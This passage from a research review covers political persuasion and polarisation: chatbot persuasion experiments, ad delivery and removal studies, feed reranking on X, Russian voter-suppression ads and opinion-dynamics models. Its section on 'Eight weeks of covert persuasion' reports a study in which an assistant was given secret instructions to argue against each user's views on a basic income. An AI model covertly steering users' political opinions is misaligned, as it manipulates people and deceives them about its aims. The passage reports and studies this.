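
Opinions moved most among people who started out opposed, whom the average chatbot shifted by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 points for all participants. When a chatbot argues one side to a whole population, this pattern tends to bring opponents closer to supporters, although supporters also have less room to move on the scale. This is an inference, because the researchers reported shifts in average opinion and not the distance between camps. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after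 a month.

### Chatbots against campaign ads and expert persuaders

Tailoring may matter less than the format if a general-purpose chatbot is already very persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models released in 2025 with campaign ads, in two studies with 19,145 participants in total. The models had no profiles of the participants. In the first study, participants either watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing for a position or discussed the issue with a chatbot.

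The ad raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. When the message opposed a higher minimum wage, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points and the ad by an estimated 5.9. The second comparison is less reliable because a technical fault left the ad blank, so the researchers took its effect from an earlier experiment and adjusted for differences between the samples.

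The chatbots also had more opportunity to persuade. A typical conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot, several times more than a short video can hold. The experiment therefore compares whole conversations with whole videos and does not show that an AI's arguments are more persuasive word for word.

Chen and colleagues also complicate the claim that facts drive persuasion. They reused an instruction from the 2025 experiments that told the model to argue with evidence, and found no overall benefit. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect on opinion from 17.4 to 20.3 points but nearly halved GPT-5's, from 20.4 to 11.0. In the conversations, explicit sources and numbers had almost no association with opinion change, while urging people to take a concrete action, such as calling a representative, had the strongest. These are correlations, and a chatbot might suggest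 action mainly to people it has already persuaded. The best general strategy seems to depend on the model, which is one more reason to test messages before trying to personalise them.

In the second study, each chatbot argued against the participant's own view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved people who opposed a policy 26 points towards supporting it, and supporters 12 points the other way. Sending each side the other's arguments would have brought their opinions closer together, at least for a while. The researchers measured attitudes only immediately after the conversation, and they name polarisation as a question for future work.

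*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares several leading AI models with human persuaders, a harder standard than an ad. It reports 18,978 conversations between 6,923 people and either a human persuader or a model. The human persuaders typed their arguments, and most competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
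|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had picked the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They then had about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, which showed them what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the gain could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. None of the 275 people in the first two studies did better than the AI's average once the researchers allowed for luck.

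The AI's advantage came mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Adapting to the listener did not help the human persuaders in the same way. In 71% of their conversations they said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

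These experiments did not test the use of personal data, but they show how persuasive an AI can be when it makes a general case at length. A tailored message now has to do better than that. Among people who began on the other side, 48% ended up supporting the AI's position, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

The AI also influenced behaviour. In a separate study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence relative to a neutral chat, while canvassers from a firm that had long raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

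Much of this effect was temporary. When 2,782 participants rated the political issues again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. A single conversation can thus have a small effect that lasts most of a year, but a campaign would have to keep talking to people to keep the initial effect. The study did not measure whether the population became more or less divided.

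### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Every chatbot experiment so far paid people to discuss a political issue. Velez and colleagues tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to bring up politics. They built a general assistant with features like those of commercial products, such as web search and voice input, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants who already used AI could bring over a summary of their preferences from their usual chatbot.

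After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers divided 3,160 people at random into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- One group kept the unmodified assistant.
- Another used an assistant with secret instructions to argue against the participant's own view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally, and at most once in a conversation.
- A third group used the unmodified assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about a basic income in the final survey.

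The issue favoured the chatbot because few voters have firm views on a basic income, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money. The researchers also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
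| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Typical words about a basic income in one conversation | 54 | 212 |

The covert effect on the three-question scale was barely distinguishable from zero, and the 1-point change in support for the payment was indistinguishable from zero. This is partly because the assistant raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. Only a third of the group had encountered it after five weeks, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to give the assistant more chances to raise it.

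Rarity is only part of the explanation. The estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded. A brief remark in a conversation about something else is probably much less persuasive than a full discussion.

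The timing of the surveys also favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall figure, among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those whose conversations had offered one in the previous seven days. These comparisons are less secure because they depend on how people used the assistant, but they fit with the other experiments, which found that effects faded. The covert effect showed no sign of building up across the weekly surveys.

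Participants whom the assistant covertly tried to persuade were also more likely than the control group to feel that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were small, about 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, but the researchers had deliberately made the assistant's instruction restrained. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people and lose more users. The experiment did not test a model specially trained to persuade, which might be more effective.

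The assistant chose its side according to each user's opinion and already had some information about them, so this was a form of microtargeting. The experiment cannot show how much this tailoring contributed, because it had no covert version in which the assistant argued the same side to everyone. It also did not measure polarisation directly. The covert arguments moved opponents of a basic income 0.057 standard deviations towards it and supporters 0.022 away from it, so they drew the two sides slightly closer. A sender who wanted to divide people would more likely instruct the assistant to strengthen each user's existing view, and none of these experiments tested that.

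## Have targeted ads, ranked feeds or covert campaigns polarised real users?

Field experiments have not so far found that political ads polarise the people who see them. In the most thorough one, Meta removed every political ad from thousands of Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, and users' polarisation did not measurably change. Ranked feeds have had clearer effects. On X, changing how much political hostility people saw altered their feelings towards the opposing party, and switching on its ranking algorithm made users' opinions on policy more conservative. Researchers know least about covert campaigns, and the best recent evidence on them concerns whether people voted rather than what they believed.

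### Who ends up seeing a political ad

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, spent about $13,700 on Facebook ads to learn how the platform decides who within a target audience sees an ad. Some ads used content from Democratic and Republican campaigns, and others were neutral ads about politics. The ads had the same targeting, budget and timing, so any difference in audience had to come from Facebook's delivery.

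Over 65% of the users who saw ads with content from Democratic campaigns were registered Democrats, compared with under 40% for ads with Republican content and 47% for neutral ads. The skew was stronger when the researchers used Facebook's guesses about users' politics to build a half-liberal, half-conservative audience. Liberals made up over 60% of the people who saw the Democratic ads and 25% of those who saw the Republican ads. There was no skew when the researchers targeted people who had donated to campaigns, which they call surprising.

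Facebook also charged more to reach people on the other political side. The table shows the results for three ads that the researchers aimed at the same conservative audience.

| Ad | Users reached | Price per 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|
| For Donald Trump | 7,588 | $10.98 |
| Neutral | 6,584 | $12.65 |
| For Bernie Sanders | 4,772 | $15.39 |

A liberal audience produced the reverse pattern. The ad auction probably explains the prices, because an ad that Facebook expects a user to ignore needs a higher bid to win. The researchers also ran ads that looked neutral to users but that Facebook's system treated as linked to a candidate's website. The skew persisted, so Facebook partly decides who sees an ad before any user has reacted to it.

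Limits on microtargeting may therefore do little to broaden audiences. If an advertiser targets everyone, the platform has more people to choose from and more control over who sees the ad. Ali and colleagues found this effect strongest for small budgets, because Facebook starts with the users it considers most relevant. They could measure only their own ads, and they did not test whether anyone's opinion changed. Their concern that ad delivery might polarise users is consistent with the voter model with personal sources, in which propaganda that reached only people who already agreed widened the gap between the two groups. To find out whether real ads polarise users, researchers have to vary who sees them.

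### Taking the ads away

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US election*, ran an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. Meta collaborated on the study but could not block its publication. On each platform, Meta replaced all political ads in the feeds of a random group with other ads. On Facebook, a further group lost only list-targeted ads, which use data that the advertiser supplies, such as lists of its customers or website visitors. Control groups kept their usual ads.

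The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political ads a week. Half saw about nine or fewer, while the most exposed 1% saw at least 175. Most of the presidential ads that people saw came from their own side:

- By a narrow definition based on financial ties, 93% of the partisan presidential ads that Democrats saw were pro-Democratic, and 83% of those that Republicans saw were pro-Republican.
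- By a broader definition based on the ads' text, 46% of presidential ads asked for donations and 26% tried to persuade.
- Undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds.

Delivery algorithms may account for some of the partisan pattern, but at least 73% of presidential ads were list-targeted, so the campaigns probably meant to reach their own supporters. This differs from the common fear that campaigns use personal data to single out wavering voters.

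The researchers measured affective polarisation and issue polarisation (how closely a person's opinions match their party's positions). Removing political ads had no detectable effect on either, among Democrats or Republicans. It also had no detectable effect on political knowledge, turnout or trust in the election. Removing only the list-targeted ads cut the number of presidential ads from 4.7 to 0.55 a week and again had no detectable effect on polarisation.

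The results rule out effects on polarisation larger than 0.043 standard deviations. Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, according to an estimate cited by Allcott and colleagues, so the experiment could have missed an effect equal to about two years of that growth. It is strong evidence against the claim that ads in the last weeks of a campaign divide voters sharply, but weaker evidence against the claim that ads add to polarisation slowly over many elections.

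The ads may still have won votes. Allcott and colleagues estimate that seeing them gave the viewers' own party two net votes per 100 people, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to 4.2. At the upper end of that interval, $1,000 of advertising would have bought 30 net votes, compared with about six in an earlier estimate for television. A campaign could therefore reasonably keep buying ads that have no visible effect on public opinion. If the effect on votes is real, the ads made each party's supporters slightly more loyal in their voting without measurably changing how they felt about the other side.

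### Eight months of ads against one candidate

A campaign longer than six weeks might have a larger effect. In 2020 Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on digital ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. It excluded a random group of voters from the campaign, so *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) could compare the official voting records of both groups. People in the targeted group were shown ads 754 times on average.

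Acronym chose its targets much as Madsen and Pilditch's simulated campaign did. It targeted people whom a statistical model scored between 30 and 70 out of 100 for support for Trump and between 20 and 80 for likelihood of voting. It also concentrated on people who followed politics little or were unlikely to have a degree.

| Group | Effect on turnout, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.06 |
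| People leaning towards Biden (Trump score 30 to 40) | +0.4 |
| People leaning towards Trump (Trump score 60 to 70) | −0.3 |

The overall effect was indistinguishable from zero. The 0.7-point difference between the two groups of leaners was only just distinguishable from zero (confidence interval 0 to 1.4). The difference was 1.0 point in Biden's favour among early votes and 0.3 points in Trump's favour among votes cast in person on election day. Some of the early gain may have come from Biden supporters voting sooner.

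The one-sided campaign moved the two groups' behaviour slightly apart. Aggarwal and colleagues had no data on vote choice or attitudes, so it is unclear whether the groups' opinions also moved apart. Trump leaners who stayed at home may have come to think less of him, or they may have liked him as much as before but lost enthusiasm.

The video ad that Chen and colleagues tested had a far larger effect, but its viewers sat through it in a survey and gave their opinion immediately afterwards. People on a platform can scroll past an ad, see messages from the other side, and may have months to forget the ad before they vote. An ad with a large effect in a survey can therefore have a tiny effect in a campaign.

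### Larger estimates from 2016

Studies without random assignment have produced much larger estimates. *Politics in the Facebook Era* (Liberini, Redoano and colleagues, 2025) used the price of Facebook ads to measure how hard campaigns were trying to reach each audience in 2016, since prices should rise when rival campaigns compete for the same people. The study matched daily prices for audiences defined by traits such as ideology, gender and location to people in a national election survey. Respondents were interviewed on different, randomly assigned dates, so similar people faced different amounts of campaigning between their interview and the election.

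A 2018 working paper by Liberini and colleagues, based on 2,414 survey respondents, estimates that Facebook campaigning made core Republican voters 5 to 10% more likely to vote. It estimates that the campaigning also made previously unaligned voters who used Facebook regularly at least 5% more likely to choose Trump, but did not help Hillary Clinton. The version published in 2025 also names Trump as the main beneficiary. The only evidence on polarisation is a weak result in the working paper that Republican men without a college education became less likely to change their minds about whom to support.

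Ad prices are an indirect measure of political persuasion, so the randomised experiments deserve more weight. Shops and other businesses compete for the same users, and the data do not show whether a respondent saw a political ad. The audit by Ali and colleagues also found that the price of reaching one audience at one time varied by 40% depending on the ad. The estimated effect on Republican turnout is more than ten times the 0.4 points that Acronym's ads achieved among Biden leaners. The elections and candidates differed, but a gap that wide suggests the price data captured something besides the ads.

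### Ranked feeds

Ads are a small part of what people see. In one experiment on X, they made up five of every 35 posts the server sent, so the ranking of the other 30 could matter more than the ads.

The collaboration between researchers and Meta that removed the ads also tested feed ranking on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed, and Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced how much Facebook users saw from like-minded sources. Both changes lasted for months and altered what people saw, but neither had a measurable effect on polarisation. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) found that staying off the platforms in the run-up to the vote had little or no effect on people's political views or their negative opinions of the opposing party.

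By contrast, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the tweets that the engagement-based algorithm of Twitter (now X) chose for users with those they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm's choices expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the other political side. Among political tweets, the algorithm amplified anger most, by 0.75 standard deviations. Readers reported that the chosen tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side. These reactions were to individual tweets and may not last.

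Piccardi and colleagues therefore changed people's feeds and measured the result in a field experiment, which they describe in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). They did not need the platform's help. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted each batch of posts in X's "For You" feed, the one that the recommendation system produces. The process had four steps:

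1. The extension extracted the text of every post in the batch, including any post it quoted.
2. A classifier picked out the political posts.
3. A remote server scored these posts for hostility towards political opponents.
4. The server reordered the batch, so that participants saw either more or less of this hostility, and returned it to the browser.

In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people who saw less hostility came to feel warmer towards the opposing party, and people who saw more came to feel colder. The experiment lasted days and Meta's lasted months, so short duration alone cannot explain why Meta's experiments found nothing. A better explanation is that Piccardi and colleagues changed only how much hostility people saw, whereas a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook it cut uncivil content but increased political content and content from untrustworthy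 sources, and the effects of these changes may have partly cancelled out.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer another explanation, based on users' previous feed setting. In 2023, they assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and compared the results for people who had previously used each one.

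Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Trump unacceptable. Switching the other way did not produce a matching shift in the opposite direction.

Gauthier and colleagues attributed this asymmetry to the accounts people followed. They reported that the algorithm promoted conservative content, demoted posts by traditional media and led users to follow conservative activists. Users kept following these activists after the algorithm was turned off, so the activists' posts still appeared in their feeds. This resembles the majority-rule model, where a source that has overturned a majority can reduce its influence without the old majority returning. The cause is different, because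 on X the lasting change was in which accounts users followed.

Lasting effects from earlier use of a ranked feed could explain the null results at Meta. According to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, the earlier experiments could not determine whether the algorithm had already shaped people's views before the researchers switched it off. Facebook's users had spent years with a ranked feed. If it had changed whom they followed and what they believed, a few months without it would not undo that. The platforms and years also differ, so the two sets of results do not strictly contradict each other.

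A shift towards conservative opinions does not polarise users if liberals and conservatives move equally far. Gauthier and colleagues detected no effect on which party people identified with. In a summary by the University of St.Gallen, the researchers suggest that opinions on current issues may change within weeks, while political identities take much longer. X's algorithm behaved more like an external source with a fixed lean, intended or not, than like the personal sources in the voter model, which repeat each user's own views.

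### Covert campaigns

The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organisation, ran the best-known covert campaign. It posed as American activists around the 2016 election, posting on Twitter and buying ads on Facebook.

Studies of the IRA's Twitter accounts disagree. Ruck and colleagues found that every 25,000 additional retweets of IRA posts predicted a one percent rise in Trump's poll numbers, but the same news could have driven both. Using a 2017 survey of partisans, Bail and colleagues (2020) found little evidence that interacting with IRA accounts changed political attitudes. Eady and colleagues (2023) found that the accounts' followers were heavily concentrated among Republicans, with no evidence that following the accounts changed anyone's reported vote. A campaign that mostly reaches people who already agree has few votes to change, although it could still harden their views.

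Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, object that these studies inferred exposure from signs such as following an account. People choose whom to follow, so followers may differ from others before they read any posts. Kim and colleagues instead used an app that recorded the Facebook ads people saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election. About 13,500 people, who resembled the US voting-age population, used the app. The researchers then linked the ads each person saw to official records of whether that person voted.

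They looked for ads that discouraged voting, which included four types:

- calls to boycott the election
- deceptive messages about voting
- promotion of third-party candidates
- attacks on a candidate from the target's own side

They found 59,771 such ads, all from sponsors that had not reported their campaigning to the US authorities. Some came from the IRA, which aimed ads at Black voters by selecting users interested in terms such as "Martin Luther King, Jr." and "Malcolm X". The definition is broad, since an ad for a third-party candidate might be ordinary persuasion, but the ads were clearly targeted. According to Barncard's *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities*, minority users in the targeted areas received nearly ten times as many of these ads as white people in white-majority counties outside the battleground states.

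People who saw the ads were less likely to vote, but the size of the difference depends on the comparison.

| People who saw the ads, compared with | Difference in turnout |
|---|---|
| People who did not, identical on 35 characteristics | 5.7 points lower |
| Everyone who did not, weighted to match on those characteristics | 1.86 points lower |
| People who saw other political ads but not these | Lower, but possibly by chance |
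| People who saw no political ads | No significant difference |

The researchers prefer the estimate of 1.86 points because it uses far more people than the exact matches. The last row weakens the claim that the ads kept people at home, since people who saw no political ads are a natural baseline. Other political ads were associated with higher turnout, so part of the 1.86 points may come from comparing the targets with people whom ordinary campaigns had encouraged to vote.

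Two of the study's figures are easy to misread. It equates 1.86 points with 4.7 million lost votes, but 4.7 million is 1.86% of about 253 million people, roughly the entire voting-age population. The ads would have prevented that many votes only if every adult had seen them. The study also reports that turnout was 14.2 points lower among non-white voters in the targeted areas who saw the ads than among white voters in other parts of the country who did not. It cites a gap of about 12 points between white and non-white turnout in that election, so much of the difference may have had nothing to do with the ads.

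A more relevant comparison is between people in the targeted areas who saw the ads and similar people there who did not. Among non-white voters, the estimated difference was 17.3 points, although estimates for some small groups are imprecise. So large a difference is hard to reconcile with Acronym's experiment, in which hundreds of ad showings per person lowered turnout among Trump leaners by 0.3 points. Participants in the 2016 study saw between four and five ads on average, if each of the 59,771 ads was a single showing.

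Kim and colleagues argue that their data avoid self-selection because users see an ad only when an advertiser has targeted them. But Ali and colleagues showed that Facebook also chooses among the targeted users according to how it expects them to respond, so people who see an ad may differ from their neighbours in ways that the study's 35 characteristics miss. A check against turnout in 2012, before any of the ads ran, supported the result. Kim and colleagues urge caution about cause and effect, and the evidence is stronger for a link between these ads and lower turnout than for any estimate of its size.

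Aggarwal and colleagues judge it implausible that the IRA's Facebook ads changed the 2016 election result, because the IRA spent about $150,000 on them, roughly a sixtieth of Acronym's budget. This argument does not cover the IRA's unpaid posts or the other undisclosed sponsors.

The suppression ads also had a different aim from the one that opinion models usually study. Kim and colleagues describe the strategy as asymmetric demobilisation, in which a sender discourages only one side's supporters from voting. Such a campaign can change an election without changing anyone's opinion on the issues or widening the gap between two camps. A two-opinion model would miss this effect because it always counts every agent towards one side or the other.

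### What a null result can and cannot exclude

The null results rule out a large effect on the average participant during the weeks of each experiment, but not effects that began earlier, affected only a few people or spread between users.

Participants in the 2020 ad experiment had already seen years of political advertising, so removing ads for six weeks measured only the effect of those weeks' ads. The election was also fiercely contested and heavily covered, and Allcott and colleagues note that ads may have more effect early in a campaign or in elections where opinions are less settled. The experiment on X shows how studying people who have already been exposed can mislead, because if Gauthier and colleagues had only switched the algorithm off, they might have concluded that it had no influence on political opinion.

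An average can also hide a strong effect on a small group. Suppose a covert campaign reaches one user in 100 and moves each of them by half a standard deviation, which would be a large effect. The average across all users moves by only 0.005 standard deviations, about a ninth of the smallest effect on polarisation that the ad experiment could rule out. Allcott and colleagues tested undecided voters, Black and Hispanic voters, and people who would normally see many political ads separately, and found no detectable effect on polarisation in any group. An effect on a narrower audience could still go undetected. Researchers need to name such groups in advance, because if they test every small group, some will show an effect by chance.

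Most of these experiments also assign users one by one, which hides any effect that spreads from person to person. Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by randomising whole municipalities in Mexico in 2018. They varied the share of the electorate that received non-partisan Facebook ads about irregularities in municipal spending. Where the governing party had few or no irregularities, its vote share rose by 6 to 7 percentage points in targeted precincts. It also rose by 3 points in untargeted precincts of the same municipalities, probably because people passed the information on. Comparing targeted with untargeted precincts in the same municipality would have shown an effect of only 3 to 4 points, about half the full effect.

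Allcott and colleagues convert the Mexican result to about 23 votes per 1,000 ad showings, compared with less than one in their own study. The Mexican estimate is very uncertain, and voters probably have less information from other sources in local elections. But the result suggests that ads can matter much more when they reach a large part of a community at once.

Spread between users can hide polarisation too, if people mostly talk to their own side. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people average their private view with their friends' expressed opinions, shows how. Suppose ads push the private views of two equal parties' supporters S points further apart, and everyone gives their friends as much total weight as their own view. If h is the share of each person's friends who belong to their own party, the gap between the parties' expressed opinions grows by

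S / (3 − 2h)

An experiment that removes the ads from a few scattered users changes only those users' private views, because their friends still see the ads. The measured effect is therefore S/2 for any h. With S = 10, it would compare with the full effect as follows.

| Share of friends in own party | True growth of the gap | Growth the experiment finds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 8.3 | 5 |
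| 100% | 10 | 5 |

The experiment measures the gap correctly if friendships cross party lines freely, but it can miss up to half of the gap if they don't. By the same reasoning, a true effect of zero would still be measured as zero, so in this model spread between users can make a small effect look smaller but cannot completely hide a large one.

Another limitation of feed experiments is that researchers rerank the feeds of only a few volunteers, so everyone else on the platform writes the same posts as before. If X showed all its users fewer hostile posts, those posts would get fewer replies and shares, and the people who write them might write fewer. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues could not measure this response, so it may understate the effect of a platform-wide change.

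Political advertising in the European Union has become harder to study since EU rules on it took effect in October 2025. Studies of targeting there can now cover only people who have explicitly agreed to let advertisers use their data, and these people may not be typical. Meta and Google also stopped selling political ads in the EU when the rules took effect, and Bär and colleagues put Facebook and Instagram at about 90% of Europe's social media market. They also mention a proposal to make platforms deliver political ads at random within the audience the advertiser has chosen. It is meant to prevent skewed delivery, but it would also help researchers, because only chance would determine who in the audience saw an ad.

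## Do the models' assumptions match how people respond?

When researchers show people someone else's opinion, most of those who change their minds move towards it, even if it is far from their own. This supports models in which a population divides because its members hear different sources. It counts against models in which a single message splits a population, because those models assume that people ignore or reject distant views. However, researchers cannot easily use these experiments to set the models' parameters, because a measured shift in opinion is not the same as the strength of an influence.

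### What would tell the rules apart

Suppose a message at 9 on a 0-to-10 scale reaches a supporter at 7 and an opponent at 2. The rules predict nearly the same response from the supporter, so the opponent's response matters most.

| Rule | Supporter | Opponent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Assimilation: both move a tenth of the way | 7.2 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Equal shifts of 0.3 | 7.3 | 2.3 | 5 |
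| Bounded confidence: people ignore views more than 3 points away | 7.2 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Repulsion: views more than 5 points away push people back | 7.2 | 1.3 | 5.9 |

The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that supporters and opponents tend to move in the same direction when they receive the same information, which would make repulsion the exception. Whether the gap between them narrows depends on who moves further. In the chatbot experiments of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, opponents moved further than the average participant, which looks more like assimilation than equal shifts.

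### Do distant or disliked views push people away?

*Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) reports two laboratory experiments that looked for repulsion. In the first, 89 students rated their opinions on 31 issues from 0 to 100. They then saw one other person's opinion on one of the issues and rated their own again. Repeating this with new people and issues produced 617 exchanges. According to the fitted equation, a student 50 points from the other person moved about 10 points closer, and one 80 points away moved about 17 points closer. Students moved away mainly when they already agreed with the other person, in which case any change of answer counts as moving away.

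The second experiment tested whether disliking a partner moves people away from the partner's opinion. In some rounds, participants learned that their partner had betrayed them in a game, sent them an insulting message or studied a different subject. Opinions moved away from the partner in 8.7% of exchanges in these rounds, compared with 7.4% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The treatment lowered the average rating of the partner only from 60 to 57 out of 100, so the experiment shows little about people who detest each other.

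When partners went on to exchange persuasive messages, opinions moved much less than they had the first time. Most opinion models give every exposure the same strength, so they may overstate the effect of repeated exposure.

Students may also be too alike, and the issues too bland, to provoke rejection. Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, therefore used Facebook ads to recruit 199 people in the Netherlands who were interested in politics. Each participant read short posts for or against development aid and tax deals with multinationals. The researchers then fitted an equation that covers several of the rules at once:

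shift towards the argument = αd(1 − γd)

Here d is the distance between the reader and the argument as a share of the scale, α is the argument's persuasiveness, and γ is how quickly its influence weakens with distance. If γ is 0, the model is pure assimilation. If γ is above 1, people further away than 1/γ move away from the argument.

The estimates were about 0.21 for α and 1.24 for γ. At these values, a reader 40 points away on a 100-point scale would move about 4 points closer, one about 80 points away would not move, and only readers beyond that would move away. This is weak evidence of repulsion, because an equation with no distance effect predicted the answers equally well. Anyone more than 80 points from an argument is also near the end of the scale and has little room to move away. Keijzer and colleagues therefore assumed that opinions extend beyond the scale, and the estimate depends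 partly on that assumption. A second study, in which 272 people read posts by earlier participants, found no clear effect in either direction.

The wording of a post mattered more to readers' responses than its distance from their own opinion. Some posts used words about harm and fairness, which tend to appeal to the left, and others used words about loyalty, authority and purity, which tend to appeal to the right. The fitted model predicts that strongly partisan readers move towards an argument at any distance if its wording suits their side. It also predicts that strongly right-wing readers move away from arguments with left-wing wording at any distance, and that strongly left-wing readers move away from arguments with right-wing wording if they are more than about 36 points away. When 62 participants answered again a week later, the wording no longer helped to predict their opinions.

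People may therefore be reacting against signs that a message comes from the other side, much as Ben did when the electric-car ad linked the car to climate action. A sender who broadcasts partisan wording to everyone would provoke this reaction, but would avoid it by fitting the wording to each audience.

Other evidence also suggests that repulsion depends on identity. Keijzer and colleagues note that studies of topics with strong party loyalties find repulsion fairly consistently, while studies of more trivial topics do not. According to Starnini and colleagues, conservatives in a field experiment on Twitter could become more extreme after a bot showed them posts from the other side.

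Spitz, AbuAkel and West (2021) told people that a particular celebrity or expert held a certain opinion. People's own views hardened when an expert disagreed with them, which looks like repulsion. Their views also hardened when a disliked celebrity agreed with them, although repulsion from that celebrity would have softened them. A rule based only on the distance between opinions cannot produce both results.

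Keijzer and colleagues put their estimates into a simulation of 50 agents to see what they imply for a whole population. Each agent heard only from the agents with the most similar opinions, and the researchers varied how many. If strong disagreement easily repelled agents, wider contact could drive the population to opposite extremes. With the measured responses, wider contact brought opinions closer together across 10,000 runs. The simulation began with evenly scattered opinions and gave everyone an equal chance to speak, so it may underestimate polarisation on platforms where people with extreme views post most. The sociologist Mäs describes an online experiment with a similar result in *An empirical study on micro influence and macro dynamics of opinion formation*. People shifted towards the average of others' opinions in proportion to their distance from it, and polarisation fell when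 they could influence one another.

### Do people ignore distant views?

The experiments give little support to the sharp cut-off in bounded-confidence models. In the first experiment by Takács and colleagues, people moved further when the other opinion was more distant. Starnini and colleagues describe an experiment by Chacoma and Zanette in which people most often kept their opinion, less often compromised and least often adopted the other person's. Their choice depended on how confident each person was, not on how far apart their opinions were. However, an experiment on wealth redistribution found that people converged more with peers they felt close to, and in the equation fitted by Keijzer and colleagues, influence weakens with distance.

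The difference between weak influence and none matters in the models. In the example with five agents, the population split permanently because two of them had drifted just beyond the limit. If influence only weakened at that distance, the two groups would keep influencing each other, and the split would form more slowly or eventually close.

People on platforms might also never meet distant views, which would have the same effect as ignoring them. *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation* (Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark, 2026) argues that earlier studies of this question did not separate friendly from hostile interactions. The paper uses machine learning to separate them in Twitter debates and reaches the conclusion in its title. A model in which opposing camps have no contact would therefore describe those debates poorly, although hostile contact need not push opinions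 further apart.

### Which routes to division survive

Taylor's model with a separate source for each community needs only assimilation, because people move towards what they hear and each community hears something different. None of these experiments weakens the model, but they leave open whether real audiences hear sufficiently separate sources.

Reinforcement among people who already agree also has experimental support. Starnini and colleagues describe a British experiment in which people discussed immigration policy on Zoom. In like-minded groups, opinions became more extreme and dislike of the other side grew, while in mixed groups dislike fell. An earlier experiment by Mäs and Flache found that exchanging arguments can explain polarisation without repulsion, since people tend to pick up arguments for the side they already favour. This fits directional updating. A campaign that sends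 supporters more arguments for their own side could thus widen a division without repelling anyone.

### Following one person or following the majority

In two-opinion models, the important assumption is whether people copy one person at random or follow a local majority, because opposed sources divide a population far more easily when people copy one person.

Experiments disagree about which assumption is closer to the truth. They can be compared using the voter model in which an opinion's pull is its share raised to a power. According to Starnini and colleagues, research on social impact, such as Latané's, finds a power below 1, while research on conformity finds a power above 1. One analysis found conformity but could hardly distinguish it from plain copying.

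The social-impact studies mostly involve people without strong prior opinions, whereas the conformity studies test people who already have an opinion, often by having their peers contradict what they can see for themselves. Starnini and colleagues think the conformity setting is closer to opinion models. If they are right, opinion on a new issue may follow the voter model and on an established one something closer to majority rule, which would make new issues easier to influence.

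### From a measured effect to an influence strength

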